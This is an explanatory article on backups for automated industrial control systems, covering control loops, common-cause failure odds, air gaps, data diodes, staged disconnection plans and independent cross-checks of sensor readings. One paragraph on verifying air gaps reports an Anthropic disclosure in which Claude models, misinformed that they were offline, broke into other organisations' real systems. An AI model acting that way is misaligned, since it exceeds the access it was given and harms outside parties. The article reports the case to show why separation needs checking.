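# Isolated and Manual Backups for Automated Control Systems at Remote, High-Stakes Sites

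## Why automated controllers are given separate backups

An automated control system keeps a machine or an industrial process within set limits without constant human adjustment. Power stations, refineries, pipelines, waterworks and spacecraft depend on such systems. Operators also keep other ways of measuring and commanding the same equipment, in case the automatic system fails or they have reason to doubt it. These backups range from a pressure gauge screwed into a pipe to a complete second shutdown system. Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from office systems such as email and payroll.

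### The control loop

In a small example plant, a pump lifts water into a tank five metres deep, and the water drains steadily to its users. A level sensor measures the depth and sends the reading to the controller, the automatic system that reads sensors and commands equipment. The controller starts the pump when the water falls to two metres and stops it at four. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the water. The water level rises by one metre an hour when the pump is on and falls by a quarter of a metre an hour when it is off. An operator follows the level on a screen and can change the controller's start and stop settings from there.

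NIST, the US standards agency, calls this circuit of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. The tank's loop is closed because the pump changes the level and the level determines what the pump does next. In an open loop, fixed settings control the output, as when a timer runs the pump for two hours every morning regardless of the level. In manual mode, people control the equipment completely. Plants contain many loops, some nested, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. People may be too slow or too inconsistent to take over the fastest ones.

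Suppose the sensor sticks at three metres while the pump is running. Three metres is below the stopping point, so the controller keeps the pump on, as designed, and two hours later the water reaches the rim. The screen takes its figure from the same sensor, so it shows three metres throughout, and an operator who looks only at the screen cannot notice the fault. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook that draws mainly on records from Norwegian oil and gas facilities, gives a stuck sensor as an example of a dangerous failure. It separates dangerous failures that an automatic self-test catches at once from those that stay hidden until somebody tests the equipment or the equipment has to act (a "demand").

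A cheap float switch would have prevented the overflow. The float hangs in the tank at four and a half metres, and when the water lifts it, the switch cuts the power to the pump. The switch is hardwired, meaning that it works through dedicated wires and a simple circuit instead of a computer or network. The float and switch form an independent channel, a path for measuring or commanding that does not pass through the controller or share its sensors, power or software. Stopping the pump puts the tank into a safe state, a condition that equipment can hold for a stated time without causing harm. Here that time is 18 hours, which is how long the tank can supply its users from four and a half metres. After that, an idle pump is no longer safe for anyone who cannot do without the water.

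Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants often have a safety instrumented system, a larger version of the float switch. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold.

### Analog, isolated and manual

Descriptions of backups tend to use these three words interchangeably, although they mean different things. "Analog" refers to how a signal travels. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, a June 2026 report that Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes analog equipment as using a continuous voltage or current to represent the measured quantity. Digital equipment converts the measurement into binary numbers for a processor. Analog systems also tend to have direct wiring for each measured quantity, while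 digital systems put many functions on shared computers and data links.

"Isolated" describes what a device connects to, while "manual" describes who acts. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, the absence of any network connection. The glossary of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2020), defines an air gap as having no physical connection and no automated logical connection between two systems, which allows a person to carry a file across.

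A backup can be analog, manual or isolated without having the other two properties. A needle gauge powered by the tank's only level sensor is analog, but it shows the same reading as the screen, even when the sensor is wrong. A stop button on the operator's touchscreen is manual, but its command still travels through the controller. A second computer with its own sensor and no network connection is isolated, but it is digital and automatic. The float switch is isolated and automatic. Strictly speaking, its signal is on-or-off rather than analog, but NIST classes electromechanical relays as analog control systems, along with governors and pressure relief valves.

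NIST also separates non-digital displays and alarms, such as thermometers and pressure gauges, from non-digital manual controls, such as hand valves and breaker switches. A site needs some of each to run without its controller. Without a trustworthy gauge, an operator can stop the water with a hand valve on the tank's inlet but does not know when to do so.

### Random faults, design defects and tampering

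Operators can lose trust in a controller for three broad reasons, and the same backup does not answer all of them equally well.

Parts wear out, corrode or break. Nobody can predict when a part will fail, but engineers can estimate how often failures happen. The NRC report includes a typical rate of 1.5 failures per million hours, or one in about 76 years of running, for the processor of a programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that would probably run the tank's pump. The usual protection against these random faults is redundancy, which means having more than one unit able to do the same job. If one of two level sensors burns out, the other keeps working. The two can be identical, as long as wear in one doesn't affect wear in the other.

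Software does not wear out, but it can contain a latent design defect from the first day that does no harm until a particular combination of inputs or conditions triggers it. If the tank's program mishandles the end of daylight saving time and skips the stop command during the repeated hour, four controllers running that program will all skip it. This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several supposedly separate units for one shared reason, and US nuclear authorities have pressed reactor manufacturers to look for such failures since 1969. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) states that only a few relatively simple digital control systems can be fully tested, because more complex ones can fail in too many ways. A common-cause failure may stop a protective function from working when the plant needs it. It may also cause a spurious actuation,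 a protective action taken when nothing is wrong, which in the tank's case would leave the users without water.

The shared reason may lie outside the software. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) explains these failures by a root cause and a coupling factor that spreads it. One of its examples closely resembles the tank: the same person calibrates every level sensor on a vessel, so a mistake in the method affects them all. Using the same person is the coupling factor, which causes no failure by itself. Without it, the mistake would affect only one sensor.

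Engineers guard against latent defects through diversity. They use units that differ in design, software, maker or physical principle, so that one defect is unlikely to disable all of them. A float and an ultrasonic level sensor, for example, share few possible faults. The same reasoning applies to a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from machine learning instead of rules written by engineers.

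Deliberate tampering is harder to fit into either scheme because an intruder can choose what fails and when. Someone who has reached the plant's network can attack the main controller and its spare at the same time, and may succeed even if the two come from different makers. NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough to counter a malicious attack. Its list of possible incidents includes attackers sending operators false information to hide unauthorised changes. At the tank, the screen would show a steady three metres while water came over the rim, just as with the stuck sensor.

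The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide to isolating vital systems, attributes the threat to criminals seeking a ransom and to state-sponsored groups that gain access early so they can cause disruption in a later crisis. *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a recent case. On April 7, 2026, six US federal agencies confirmed that Iranian actors were exploiting internet-facing OT devices at water, energy and government facilities, in some cases disrupting operations and causing financial losses.

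To protect against tampering, a backup must be beyond the reach of an intruder's commands, either because it has no network connection or because it relies on wires, springs and manual operation. Isolation and manual operation usually go together. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that disconnecting vital systems will trigger manual processes, so an operator who plans to disconnect must also plan how to run the plant afterwards, possibly for a long time.

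The float switch does fairly well on all three counts because it is an additional unit, works on a different principle, and has no network connection. It does not protect against someone who climbs the tank and ties the float down.

### How shared failures change the odds

The weakness of identical copies shows up most clearly in numbers. Give the tank four identical overflow channels, each with its own sensor and controller, any one of which can stop the pump. Each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail on the same demand is

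(1/1,000)⁴ = 1/10¹²

or one in a trillion. Now let 1% of each channel's failures come from causes that strike all four at once. Reliability engineers write this share as β (beta). They split a channel's failure probability *p* into a shared part, β*p*, and an independent part, (1 − β)*p*. The chance that all four fail becomes

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻¹²

which is about 1 in 100,000. A 1% share of common causes has made total failure ten million times as likely. More copies do not help, since they shrink only the second term, which is already negligible. Two channels would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the third and fourth together remove less than a tenth of the risk.

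Even a rather poor float switch, one that fails on 1 demand in 100, can greatly improve reliability. If its failures are independent of those of the four channels, the two probabilities multiply, and everything fails on only about 1 demand in 10 million. No number of further copies of the channels could achieve this, but a crude backup of a different kind can. The gain depends entirely on that independence. If one in ten of the events that disable the four channels also disabled the float switch, most of the benefit would disappear.

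| Overflow protection | Assumption | All of it fails on about |
|---|---|---|
| Four identical channels | All failures independent | 1 demand in 10¹² |
| Four identical channels | 1% of failures shared by all four | 1 demand in 100,000 |
| Four channels and float switch | Float switch independent of the channels | 1 demand in 10 million |
| Four channels and float switch | One in ten shared events also disables the float switch | 1 demand in 900,000 |

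The 1% is only an illustration, and field evidence suggests a higher figure. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum installations, with help from staff who knew the equipment. They recommended values of β between 11% and 20%, depending on the type of equipment. For process transmitters, which include level sensors, they recommended 15%, compared with 6% in the 2013 edition of the Norwegian handbook. Results varied widely between sites, and some installations had no common-cause events for certain types of equipment, so 15% is a rough average and a poor prediction for any one plant. Ottermo and colleagues nevertheless used the study to update the handbook's values in 2021.

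With β at 15%, the formula gives about 1 total failure in 6,700 demands. This overstates the risk for four channels because the handbook defines β for a pair, and some causes that disable two units would leave a third or fourth working. For four channels of which any one is enough, the NRC report reproduces a correction factor of 0.3 from an older edition of the handbook. Applying it gives about 1 in 22,000, still more than four times worse than the illustration.

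Calculations for nuclear plants follow the same pattern. The NRC report includes an earlier study of a digital system that starts a reactor's emergency water injection. The probability that the system was unavailable was 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ with β at 1%, 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ at 10% and 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 20%, so it rose almost in proportion to β. The analysts had to assume those three values because they lacked data on digital reactor equipment. For identical copies of software, analysts often set β to 100%, reasoning that a flaw that stops one copy will stop them all, so four channels protect against it no better than one.

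The float switch may not be independent either. Ice could jam the float and the level sensors on the same night, and one technician may service everything on the tank. The most likely problem is a shared relay. If the four controllers and the float switch all stop the pump by opening the same relay, and its contacts weld shut, all five channels will detect the high water correctly but none will stop the pump.

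### Distance and irreversible harm

At a staffed plant, the last backup is often a person who walks over to look. At a remote site, that person arrives late or not at all. NIST notes that parts of a distributed system can take extensive travel to reach, and that non-digital controls may depend on operators making the trip. In the tank with the stuck sensor, the water takes two hours to reach the rim. An operator who lives twenty minutes away can close the hand valve if they hear about the problem in time. A crew four hours away can't get there before the tank overflows, so only an automatic backup already on site can prevent it.

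Once the float switch has stopped the pump, the site has 18 hours of water left. A crew four hours away will arrive well before it runs out. If the crew needs two days, the site needs a safe state that lasts longer, which might mean a bigger tank or a second pump with its own controls. Repair crews will never reach most spacecraft.

A small probability of failure matters more when the stakes are high. If overflow protection fails once in 100,000 demands, a company with 1,000 such tanks, each placing ten demands a year on its protection, should expect one overflow every ten years. With an independent float switch on every tank, it should expect one every thousand years. A water overflow only needs cleaning up, and engineers can study it to improve the design. But the first overflow from a fuel tank next to houses may be a disaster that no later improvement can undo.

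The operator of a single high-stakes site also cannot learn from experience whether the better figure is true. At ten demands a year, a protection system that fails once in 10 million demands would fail, on average, once in a million years. Confidence in the figure has to come mainly from tracing every sensor, cable, power supply and maintenance routine to check whether the backup shares anything with the controller.

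## Cutting the connections: air gaps, one-way links and planned disconnection

Network links need to be traced most carefully, because an intruder can use them from another country. The example tank has had only a controller and a screen so far, but a real waterworks would probably have more. Suppose the control room is twenty kilometres from the tank, the billing department collects flow figures over the office network, and the pump's maker can log in remotely to diagnose faults. These links are all useful, but any of them could carry a command the operator never gave.

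The operator could run the system with no outside links, an arrangement called an air gap. The operator could also install a one-way device that lets readings out but lets nothing in, or keep the links during normal operation and prepare to cut them in an emergency.

### Separate equipment and the ability to disconnect

On July 28, 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), part of the Australian Signals Directorate, published *CI Fortify – Advice for isolating vital systems*, a guide to planned disconnection. CISA (2026) announced it in the United States as joint work with the FBI and international partners. The agencies distinguish physical separation, which concerns equipment, from isolation, which concerns what a plant can do.

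An OT network is physically separate if it shares no active equipment with any other network, including switches (which join computers on a local network), routers (which pass traffic between networks) and computers. Backup generators and battery supplies can also be a hidden link, so nobody should be able to control them from a less critical network. Isolation is the ability to disconnect the system and keep operating it. It requires physical separation first, because operators can't cleanly disconnect networks that share equipment.

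If the control room and the billing department share a network switch, an intruder who takes over the switch from the office side can reach the controls, and an operator who turns it off also loses the control-room screen. A second switch solves this problem. But the system still can't run in isolation if a server at head office checks the control-room staff's passwords. Once the cable to head office is disconnected, nobody can log in to the pump or its controller, even though both are intact.

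Some operators divide a network by configuration instead of buying more equipment. A virtual local area network (VLAN) makes one physical switch behave like several, so the billing computers and the controller can share a switch without exchanging traffic. The Australian Cyber Security Centre rates such measures "minimally effective" and accepts them only as an interim step. An intruder who gains control of the switch's settings can reconnect the separated networks.

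### One-way links

An air gap also stops the readings that the billing department and the pump's maker want. A data diode, a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction, can keep those readings flowing. Most diodes use optical fibre. An ordinary fibre link has a light source and a detector at each end, so it can carry data both ways. *Data Diodes* (2026), a set of lecture notes from OT Security Notes, describes a diode as having a transmitter on the source side, a receiver on the destination side and no return fibre. OPSWAT (2024), which makes these devices, modifies standard optical parts so that one end can only transmit and the other can only receive. Even an intruder who controls every computer in the office cannot send data back through the diode, because the office end has no light source.

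No setting can reverse the direction of a data diode, whereas a firewall restricts traffic by rules, and anyone who can change those rules can change what gets through.

The installer has to point the diode in the right direction. At the tank, the transmitter belongs on the control side, so that readings can go out but commands cannot come in. Many government and military networks use the opposite direction, with the untrusted network as the source and the trusted one as the destination, according to Nexor's *Data Diode FAQs*. That arrangement keeps secrets inside the trusted network, but it would be a poor choice for the tank, because the water level isn't secret and the pump should not accept commands from outside.

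Ordinary network software often fails across a diode because its protocol, the set of rules for exchanging data, requires replies. Most programs that need reliable delivery use a protocol called TCP. To send a reading to an office database over TCP, the control-room computer first requests a connection. The database replies, and the control-room computer confirms the reply. Data moves only after this "handshake". The database then acknowledges the data it receives, and the control-room computer resends anything unacknowledged. Across a diode, the database's first reply can't reach the control-room computer, so the connection doesn't open and no readings get through.

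Makers get round this by putting a computer on each side of the fibre. *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a practitioner's paper, calls this arrangement a unidirectional gateway, though makers often sell it as a diode. OPSWAT's *TCP Streaming with MetaDefender Optical Diode* explains how it works. The computer on the protected side holds a normal TCP connection with the source and supplies all the replies itself. It sends the data over the fibre in a format that needs no reply. The computer on the far side then opens a separate TCP connection to the destination and delivers the data.

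The far computer cannot signal the near one to slow down. If readings arrive at 10 megabits a second and the office network accepts only 8, the extra 2 megabits a second must wait in memory. One gigabyte of memory (8,000 megabits) fills in 4,000 seconds, or just over an hour, after which the device must discard data. The source gets no warning because the near computer has already acknowledged every reading. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore advises operators to get specialist help with diodes and warns that a badly installed one can disrupt the plant, for instance by dropping handshakes.

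Under US nuclear guidance, one-way devices have a large role but are not sufficient on their own. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft revision of its main cybersecurity guide, describes a model design with five concentric security levels. Safety and security systems occupy Level 4, the innermost. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The NRC prefers to have hardware enforce this, with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the less secure one.

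A diode alone does not meet the NRC's requirement for layered defences, because an attacker can bypass it, for example through tampered parts from a supplier, portable media, wireless connections or physical access to the equipment. Staff also have to bring software updates past the diode, and they should check these for known malware and for tampering along the way. The NRC has since finished that revision, and the next one appears among its *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026).

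The model is one acceptable design, and any particular plant may be wired differently. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) reports that only one of the 55 operating US nuclear plants based its security plan on the NRC's guide. The other 54 used an NRC-endorsed template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body. The guide and the template each list 147 security controls.

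An analog wire can provide some of a diode's protection, because a varying current can carry the tank's water level to a display but not a program or a password. The NRC accepts analog links at strategic points as a form of digital isolation, meaning that no digital path connects a device to any other digital device. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, includes analog interfaces among the ways to separate plant control from the systems that monitor and diagnose it. In EPRI's scheme the two sides can share sensors, so a stuck sensor would still give both the wrong reading.

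For newer plants, the NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), also a draft, recommends that the networks of the most critical systems not extend beyond those systems' physically secured areas. A diode can serve as the boundary. The draft allows remote operation if the design specifies the conditions under which it can occur and gives attackers no usable wired or wireless path.

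### Planning to disconnect

CI Fortify is meant for the majority of operators, who have more connections than a reactor's innermost level and use them daily. The Australian Signals Directorate began the programme in October 2025 by urging operators of critical infrastructure to develop the ability to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly from nothing. CISA launched an American initiative of the same name on May 5, 2026, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026). CISA's target for isolation is looser, at weeks to months. CISA assumes that in a conflict, telephone and internet services and outside suppliers may all be unreliable, and intruders may already have some access to the OT network, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

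The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline for refined fuel in the United States, illustrates why a site needs to be able to keep operating after it disconnects. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, a break-in to the company's office systems led it to shut down the pipeline's controls as a precaution. Colonial could protect the controls only by halting deliveries, so all 8,850 kilometres stopped and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week.

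The July guide starts with the service the operator provides. The operator identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver it, then the most important customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a target for what those customers need. For a waterworks, the target is a volume of water per day. The tank, its pump, its controller and the control-room screen are clearly vital, but the billing system probably is not. The operator then groups the systems by how critical and how exposed they are, so that each group can have its own boundary.

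Next, staff map every connection between the vital systems and anything else, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities. For each one, they record who owns it, what it carries, how long the plant can manage without it and whom to call about it. They also keep network diagrams and the settings of every firewall and router, which they will need to build the points where they can break the connections. Isolation points inside the vital network also help by limiting how far an intruder can spread.

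The operator then writes a plan for disconnecting in stages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives an example for a fictitious electricity transmission company:

1. The company stops staff who work remotely from reaching OT. Their access normally runs through jump hosts, which are intermediate computers outside the OT network.
2. It stops remote access to OT from its own premises.
3. It cuts all connections between OT and its other systems.
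4. It cuts the lower-priority connections between its OT and that of peers, such as other utilities.
5. It isolates the OT environment and vital systems completely.

The first two stages are mostly an inconvenience, because staff can walk or drive to the equipment. From the third stage on, people have to transfer by hand the information that the office and control systems used to exchange automatically. The fourth and fifth stages affect other companies, so an operator has to work out the consequences with them beforehand.

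Each stage needs a trigger. The agencies leave the choice of triggers to the operator, which sets them in advance and ties them to its incident response plan. The waterworks might take the first step when the government warns of attacks on other utilities, the third when it finds an intruder in the office network, and the fifth when a pump starts and nobody can explain why. Without set triggers, a manager has to decide at short notice whether a possible attack justifies the disruption that disconnecting will cause, and may well wait too long.

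Even a well-planned disconnection can also come too late. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of Xage Security, argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* that attackers often get in through trusted connections, outside companies or stolen passwords well before any crisis response begins. His company sells security products, but his point holds, because malware already in the controller can act after someone pulls the cable. The Australian Signals Directorate allows for this by pairing isolation with rebuilding. It recommends keeping offline copies of firmware (the software built into devices) and configurations, tested and known to be clean, and spare equipment that crews can reach quickly.

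The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends regular tests that isolate all vital systems at the same time, because testing one system at a time can miss dependencies. For example, if the control room can use either of two password servers, tests that disconnect only one of them will succeed even though it needs at least one to work. Staff should also keep a printed copy of the isolation plan stored securely, since they would lose access to a copy on the office network once they disconnected from it.

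### What stops working after disconnection

A plant can depend on outside services that nobody thinks of as part of it. The table lists services that OT often shares with other networks, taken from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, and gives an example of how each could affect the waterworks. The last row, on licensing, comes from TechInformed, which reports that CISA's guidance also covers it.

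| Outside service | Possible effect of losing it |
|---|---|
| Login checks | Staff cannot sign in to the control-room computers |
| Time signals | Clocks drift apart, and event logs from different devices no longer line up |
| Network names and addresses | The screen cannot find the controller |
| Security certificates, which let devices verify each other | Devices reject each other's messages after a certificate expires |
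| Shared storage | Programs cannot open their settings or past readings |
| Shared host computers | Control-room software that runs on an office machine becomes unavailable |
| Backup and document systems | Staff cannot restore a failed controller, because its files are elsewhere |
| Software licences | A program stops when it cannot renew its licence with the supplier |

These failures happen at different times. Programs lose shared storage as soon as the cable is unplugged, but a device may keep a leased network address for hours or days, and a certificate may remain valid for months. A one-hour test would reveal the missing storage but not a certificate that expires in week six, so the operator also needs to check expiry dates for the whole planned disconnection. The usual remedy is to give the OT network its own copy of the service, such as a local clock or password server.

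Operators also depend on people and supplies. Crowell & Moring advise them to plan for the loss of suppliers' support, remote monitoring and cloud-hosted tools. In a widespread crisis, many operators will compete for the same repair specialists, fuel and chemicals. The July guide therefore recommends checking which service contracts promise priority and arranging emergency communication with staff and any remaining suppliers. Staff must also practise working by hand.

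Isolation also creates security risks. Disconnected systems miss software patches that fix known weaknesses, so a plant that reconnects after three months may be easier to attack than when it disconnected. Outside specialists who normally monitor the network for intrusions can see less of it while the plant is isolated.

Removable media are a more immediate problem, because staff still need to move files across the gap and now have to use memory sticks or portable disks. Most analysts think Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, reached its target this way. Many plants scan removable media on a dedicated machine before use, a practice called sheep dipping. But that machine may miss updates during isolation, and then it will not recognise the newest malware. The risk therefore rises the longer the isolation lasts, as staff carry more files across and the scanner becomes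 more out of date.

### Sites that cannot disconnect completely

The agencies concede that full physical isolation at every site "may not be operationally feasible" for organisations with dispersed sites or a core service that depends on the internet. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) applies this to many members of WaterISAC, the body that published it and through which US water utilities share security information. The waterworks with a control room twenty kilometres from its tank has the same difficulty. It can cut its links to billing and the pump's maker, but if it cuts the line to the tank, nobody in the control room can see the water level.

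The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that a company that owns a cable along the whole route reserve a pair of fibres, or a separate wavelength of light within a fibre, for vital systems. If the company rents capacity from a telephone provider, it should treat the provider's network as hostile. A dedicated device at each end should encrypt all traffic between them, and staff should be able to manage those devices only from the critical network. The agencies advise against relying on encryption built into the OT devices.

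Properly managed encryption prevents an intruder in the telephone company's network from reading the tank's data or forging a command to the pump, but the intruder can still cut the line. Encryption therefore replaces only part of what isolation provides, and the company that runs the pump also needs an emergency plan for an outage. An outage is hardest to handle at an unstaffed site, where there may be nobody to take over.

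Operators whose service depends on the internet should concentrate on defending the boundary of the OT network and be ready to rebuild vital systems quickly. They should also keep the systems that administer the network separate from everything else. Where data must cross between networks, the agencies suggest considering a cross-domain solution, a gateway designed to control what passes between networks with different levels of trust.

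These concessions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guide, which says the end state must be continued operation in isolation. CISA likewise describes the alternatives as temporary measures and physical isolation as the most risk-effective solution. A utility with hundreds of scattered pumping stations could need those temporary measures for decades. It can still isolate its most vital sites first and reduce the number of links to the others, and the agencies count every such step as an improvement.

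### Checking that the gap exists

A network diagram may have been wrong when it was drawn, and connections may have been added since. A contractor may have installed a modem, or a technician may have run a cable between two cabinets for convenience. The AI company Anthropic disclosed a failed separation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test systems online, and in four incidents the models broke into other organisations' real systems.

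The most direct check is to follow the cables. Under the NRC's guidance, plant staff start at each critical device and trace every communication path to its end. Along the way they inspect the firewalls and diodes, as well as the power, cooling and fire-suppression equipment that the device depends on. They compare what they find with the records and resolve any differences, including undocumented connections and documented ones that do not exist. Where a cable enters a wall or sealed duct, they can test it electrically, for instance with a voltmeter, to find where it leads.

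At the tank, the walk to trace the cables would start at the controller. One cable should lead to the pump, one to the level sensor and one to the encryption device on the line to the control room. A fourth cable running behind the cabinet might lead to a forgotten modem that the pump's maker installed years ago. Checking the firewall settings would not reveal the modem, because its traffic bypasses the firewall.

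Air gaps need checking even at plants with strict rules. US nuclear plants isolate their critical digital systems from the internet, according to an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, but two rounds of NRC inspections since 2022 found hundreds of deficiencies in their cybersecurity programmes. The audit does not give the number involving unexpected connections, so the total does not measure how often air gaps fail. Two inspectors spend about 35 hours each on site per visit and examine a sample of systems. From 2026 inspections will take place every three years instead of every two, which leaves most of the checking to the plants.

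After an emergency disconnection, staff need to keep checking that the networks are still separate, because somebody under pressure may plug a cable back in to get a job done. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends inspecting routing tables, the lists that network devices use to decide where to send traffic. If an entry still points from the office to the control network, traffic could use that route again once someone reconnected the cable. Devices can also log every change to these tables and alert staff when a new route appears. The agencies also advise automatic reachability tests, in which a computer on one side regularly tries to contact a computer on the other. At the waterworks, a machine in the billing department could try to contact the controller every minute and sound an alarm if it got an answer.

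## Checking the controller's readings with independent instruments

A plant disconnected from outside networks can still have a stuck sensor, or malware that got in earlier and alters the readings on the screen. Operators find these problems by comparing those readings with measurements from independent equipment.

### From the water to the screen

A reading passes through several devices before it reaches an operator. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, describes this path for the reactor instruments at Fukushima Daiichi, the nuclear power station that a tsunami struck in 2011. Water presses on a thin diaphragm in a device called a transmitter. The pressure changes the electrical resistance of a semiconductor behind the diaphragm, and a circuit converts that change into a current between 4 and 20 milliamps.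 A cable carries the current to the control room, where a converter turns it into a signal of 1 to 5 volts for the display, the alarms and the computer.

Waterworks can measure depth in the same way, because deeper water presses harder. If the example tank has a transmitter with a range of zero to five metres, a depth of three metres gives

4 + 16 × (3/5) = 13.6 milliamps

A technician who measures 13.6 milliamps on the cable knows that the screen should show three metres. If it shows anything else, the fault lies in the converter, the controller or the screen. A current of zero means a broken wire or a dead power supply, because the current should be 4 milliamps even when the tank is empty.

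An independent channel can branch off at any point along this path. It can reveal faults downstream of the branch, but it shares every fault upstream of it.

| Where the check branches off | Check at the tank | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The water itself | A person looks in or lowers a measuring stick | Any fault between the water and the screen |
| A separate opening in the tank | A second sensor with its own cable and display | Any fault the two sensors do not share |
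| The pipe leading to the transmitter | A mechanical pressure gauge | Faults in the transmitter, cable, controller or screen, but not a blocked pipe |
| The cable | A direct-wired needle gauge | Faults in the controller or screen, but not in the transmitter |
| The controller's output | A second screen | Faults in the first screen only |

A mechanical pressure gauge needs no electricity because the pressure flexes a curved metal tube, which moves a needle. Fukushima Daiichi had such gauges for reactor pressure. Checking quantities that can't be seen may require a hand sample instead. For example, to check an automatic chlorine reading, a worker fills a bottle from the tank and tests the water with a separate kit.

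### Commands mistaken for positions

Some indicators show only that a command was sent, not whether the equipment carried it out. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. The control-room light for the valve showed only that an electrical command to close had been sent, according to BTW Media. The operators thought the valve was shut, and cooling water escaped for about two hours and 22 minutes, until they closed another valve downstream.

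The operators had other evidence of a leak. The drain pipe was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the containment building, a sump was filling and the coolant pressure was falling. But the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system, was rising, and they had been trained not to overfill it. They cut the emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core without water and severely damaged it. The core would have survived the stuck valve if they had not cut the injection.

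A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also interfered with the injection. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and the crew closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers who studied the event warned that a similar one could be much worse at full power, but no advice on the correct response reached other plants before the Three Mile Island accident.

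At the tank, a "pump on" lamp wired to the start command would light up even if the motor had burned out. A switch that detects a valve's actual position or a pump's rotation is better, but it can fail too. O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues (2025) collected several examples of such failures in *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions on Operator Performance*, a study for the NRC. At Dresden Unit 2, a failed position sensor showed a relief valve as closed while it was open, and the rising temperature in the pool that received the steam surprised the operators. Measuring the pump's effect provides a further check. For example, a flow meter on the tank's inlet shows whether water is arriving.

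### Balancing the water

Flow meters on both the inlet and the outlet allow a more powerful check, because water that enters the tank and does not leave must still be there. Suppose the users draw 10 cubic metres an hour. Since the level falls by a quarter of a metre an hour when the pump is off, each metre of depth holds 40 cubic metres. One afternoon an operator throttles the pump so that it delivers only 12 cubic metres an hour. After three hours the tank should have gained

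(12 − 10) × 3 = 6 cubic metres

and the level should have risen by 6/40 of a metre, or 15 centimetres. Yet the screen shows no change.

The mismatch could mean that the level sensor has stuck, a flow meter is wrong, or the tank is leaking two cubic metres an hour. Someone can narrow this down by measuring the water's depth with a stick. If the water has risen by 15 centimetres, the level sensor is at fault.

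The sums will never match exactly, because every instrument has some error. Assume that the typical error (one standard deviation) is 2% of the volume for each flow meter and 2 centimetres, or 0.8 cubic metres of water, for each level reading. The inlet meter counts 36 cubic metres in three hours and the outlet meter 30, so their typical errors are 0.72 and 0.60 cubic metres. The change in level depends on two readings, one at the start and one at the end. If the errors are independent, they combine as

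√(0.72² + 0.60² + 0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.47 cubic metres

A mismatch of 6 cubic metres is about four times this figure, so chance would rarely produce it. The next table shows what happens at three alarm thresholds, assuming that a computer repeats the check every three hours, the flows stay the same all year and the errors follow a bell curve. A stuck sensor shows exactly zero change, so only the flow meters' combined error of 0.94 cubic metres affects the chance of missing it.

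| Mismatch that triggers the alarm | False alarms | Chance that one check misses the stuck sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cubic metres | About 120 a year | 1 in 1,500 |
| 4.5 cubic metres | About 6 a year | 1 in 18 |
| 6 cubic metres | About 1 in 8 years | 1 in 2 |

The tightest threshold misses almost no faults, but it causes a false alarm every three days, and after a few months staff will stop hurrying to check the tank. At 4.5 cubic metres, false alarms are tolerable, and a fault missed by one check has only a 1 in 18 chance of being missed by the next. Real flow meters complicate this, because one that reads 2% high today will probably read 2% high tomorrow. Staff can measure the usual mismatch while everything is working and set the alarm to go off when the mismatch differs too much from that value.

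Larger flows expose a fault sooner. In the original example, the level sensor stuck at three metres while the pump was adding a net 40 cubic metres an hour. The mismatch would pass 4.5 cubic metres in about seven minutes, nearly two hours before the water reached the rim.

This check works only if the level, inflow and outflow are all measured. To save money, a designer might leave out the inlet meter and have the computer calculate inflow from the level and outflow, but then the sums always balance, even when a sensor is wrong. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the screen shows a matching rise in inflow, which appears to the operator to explain the rising level.

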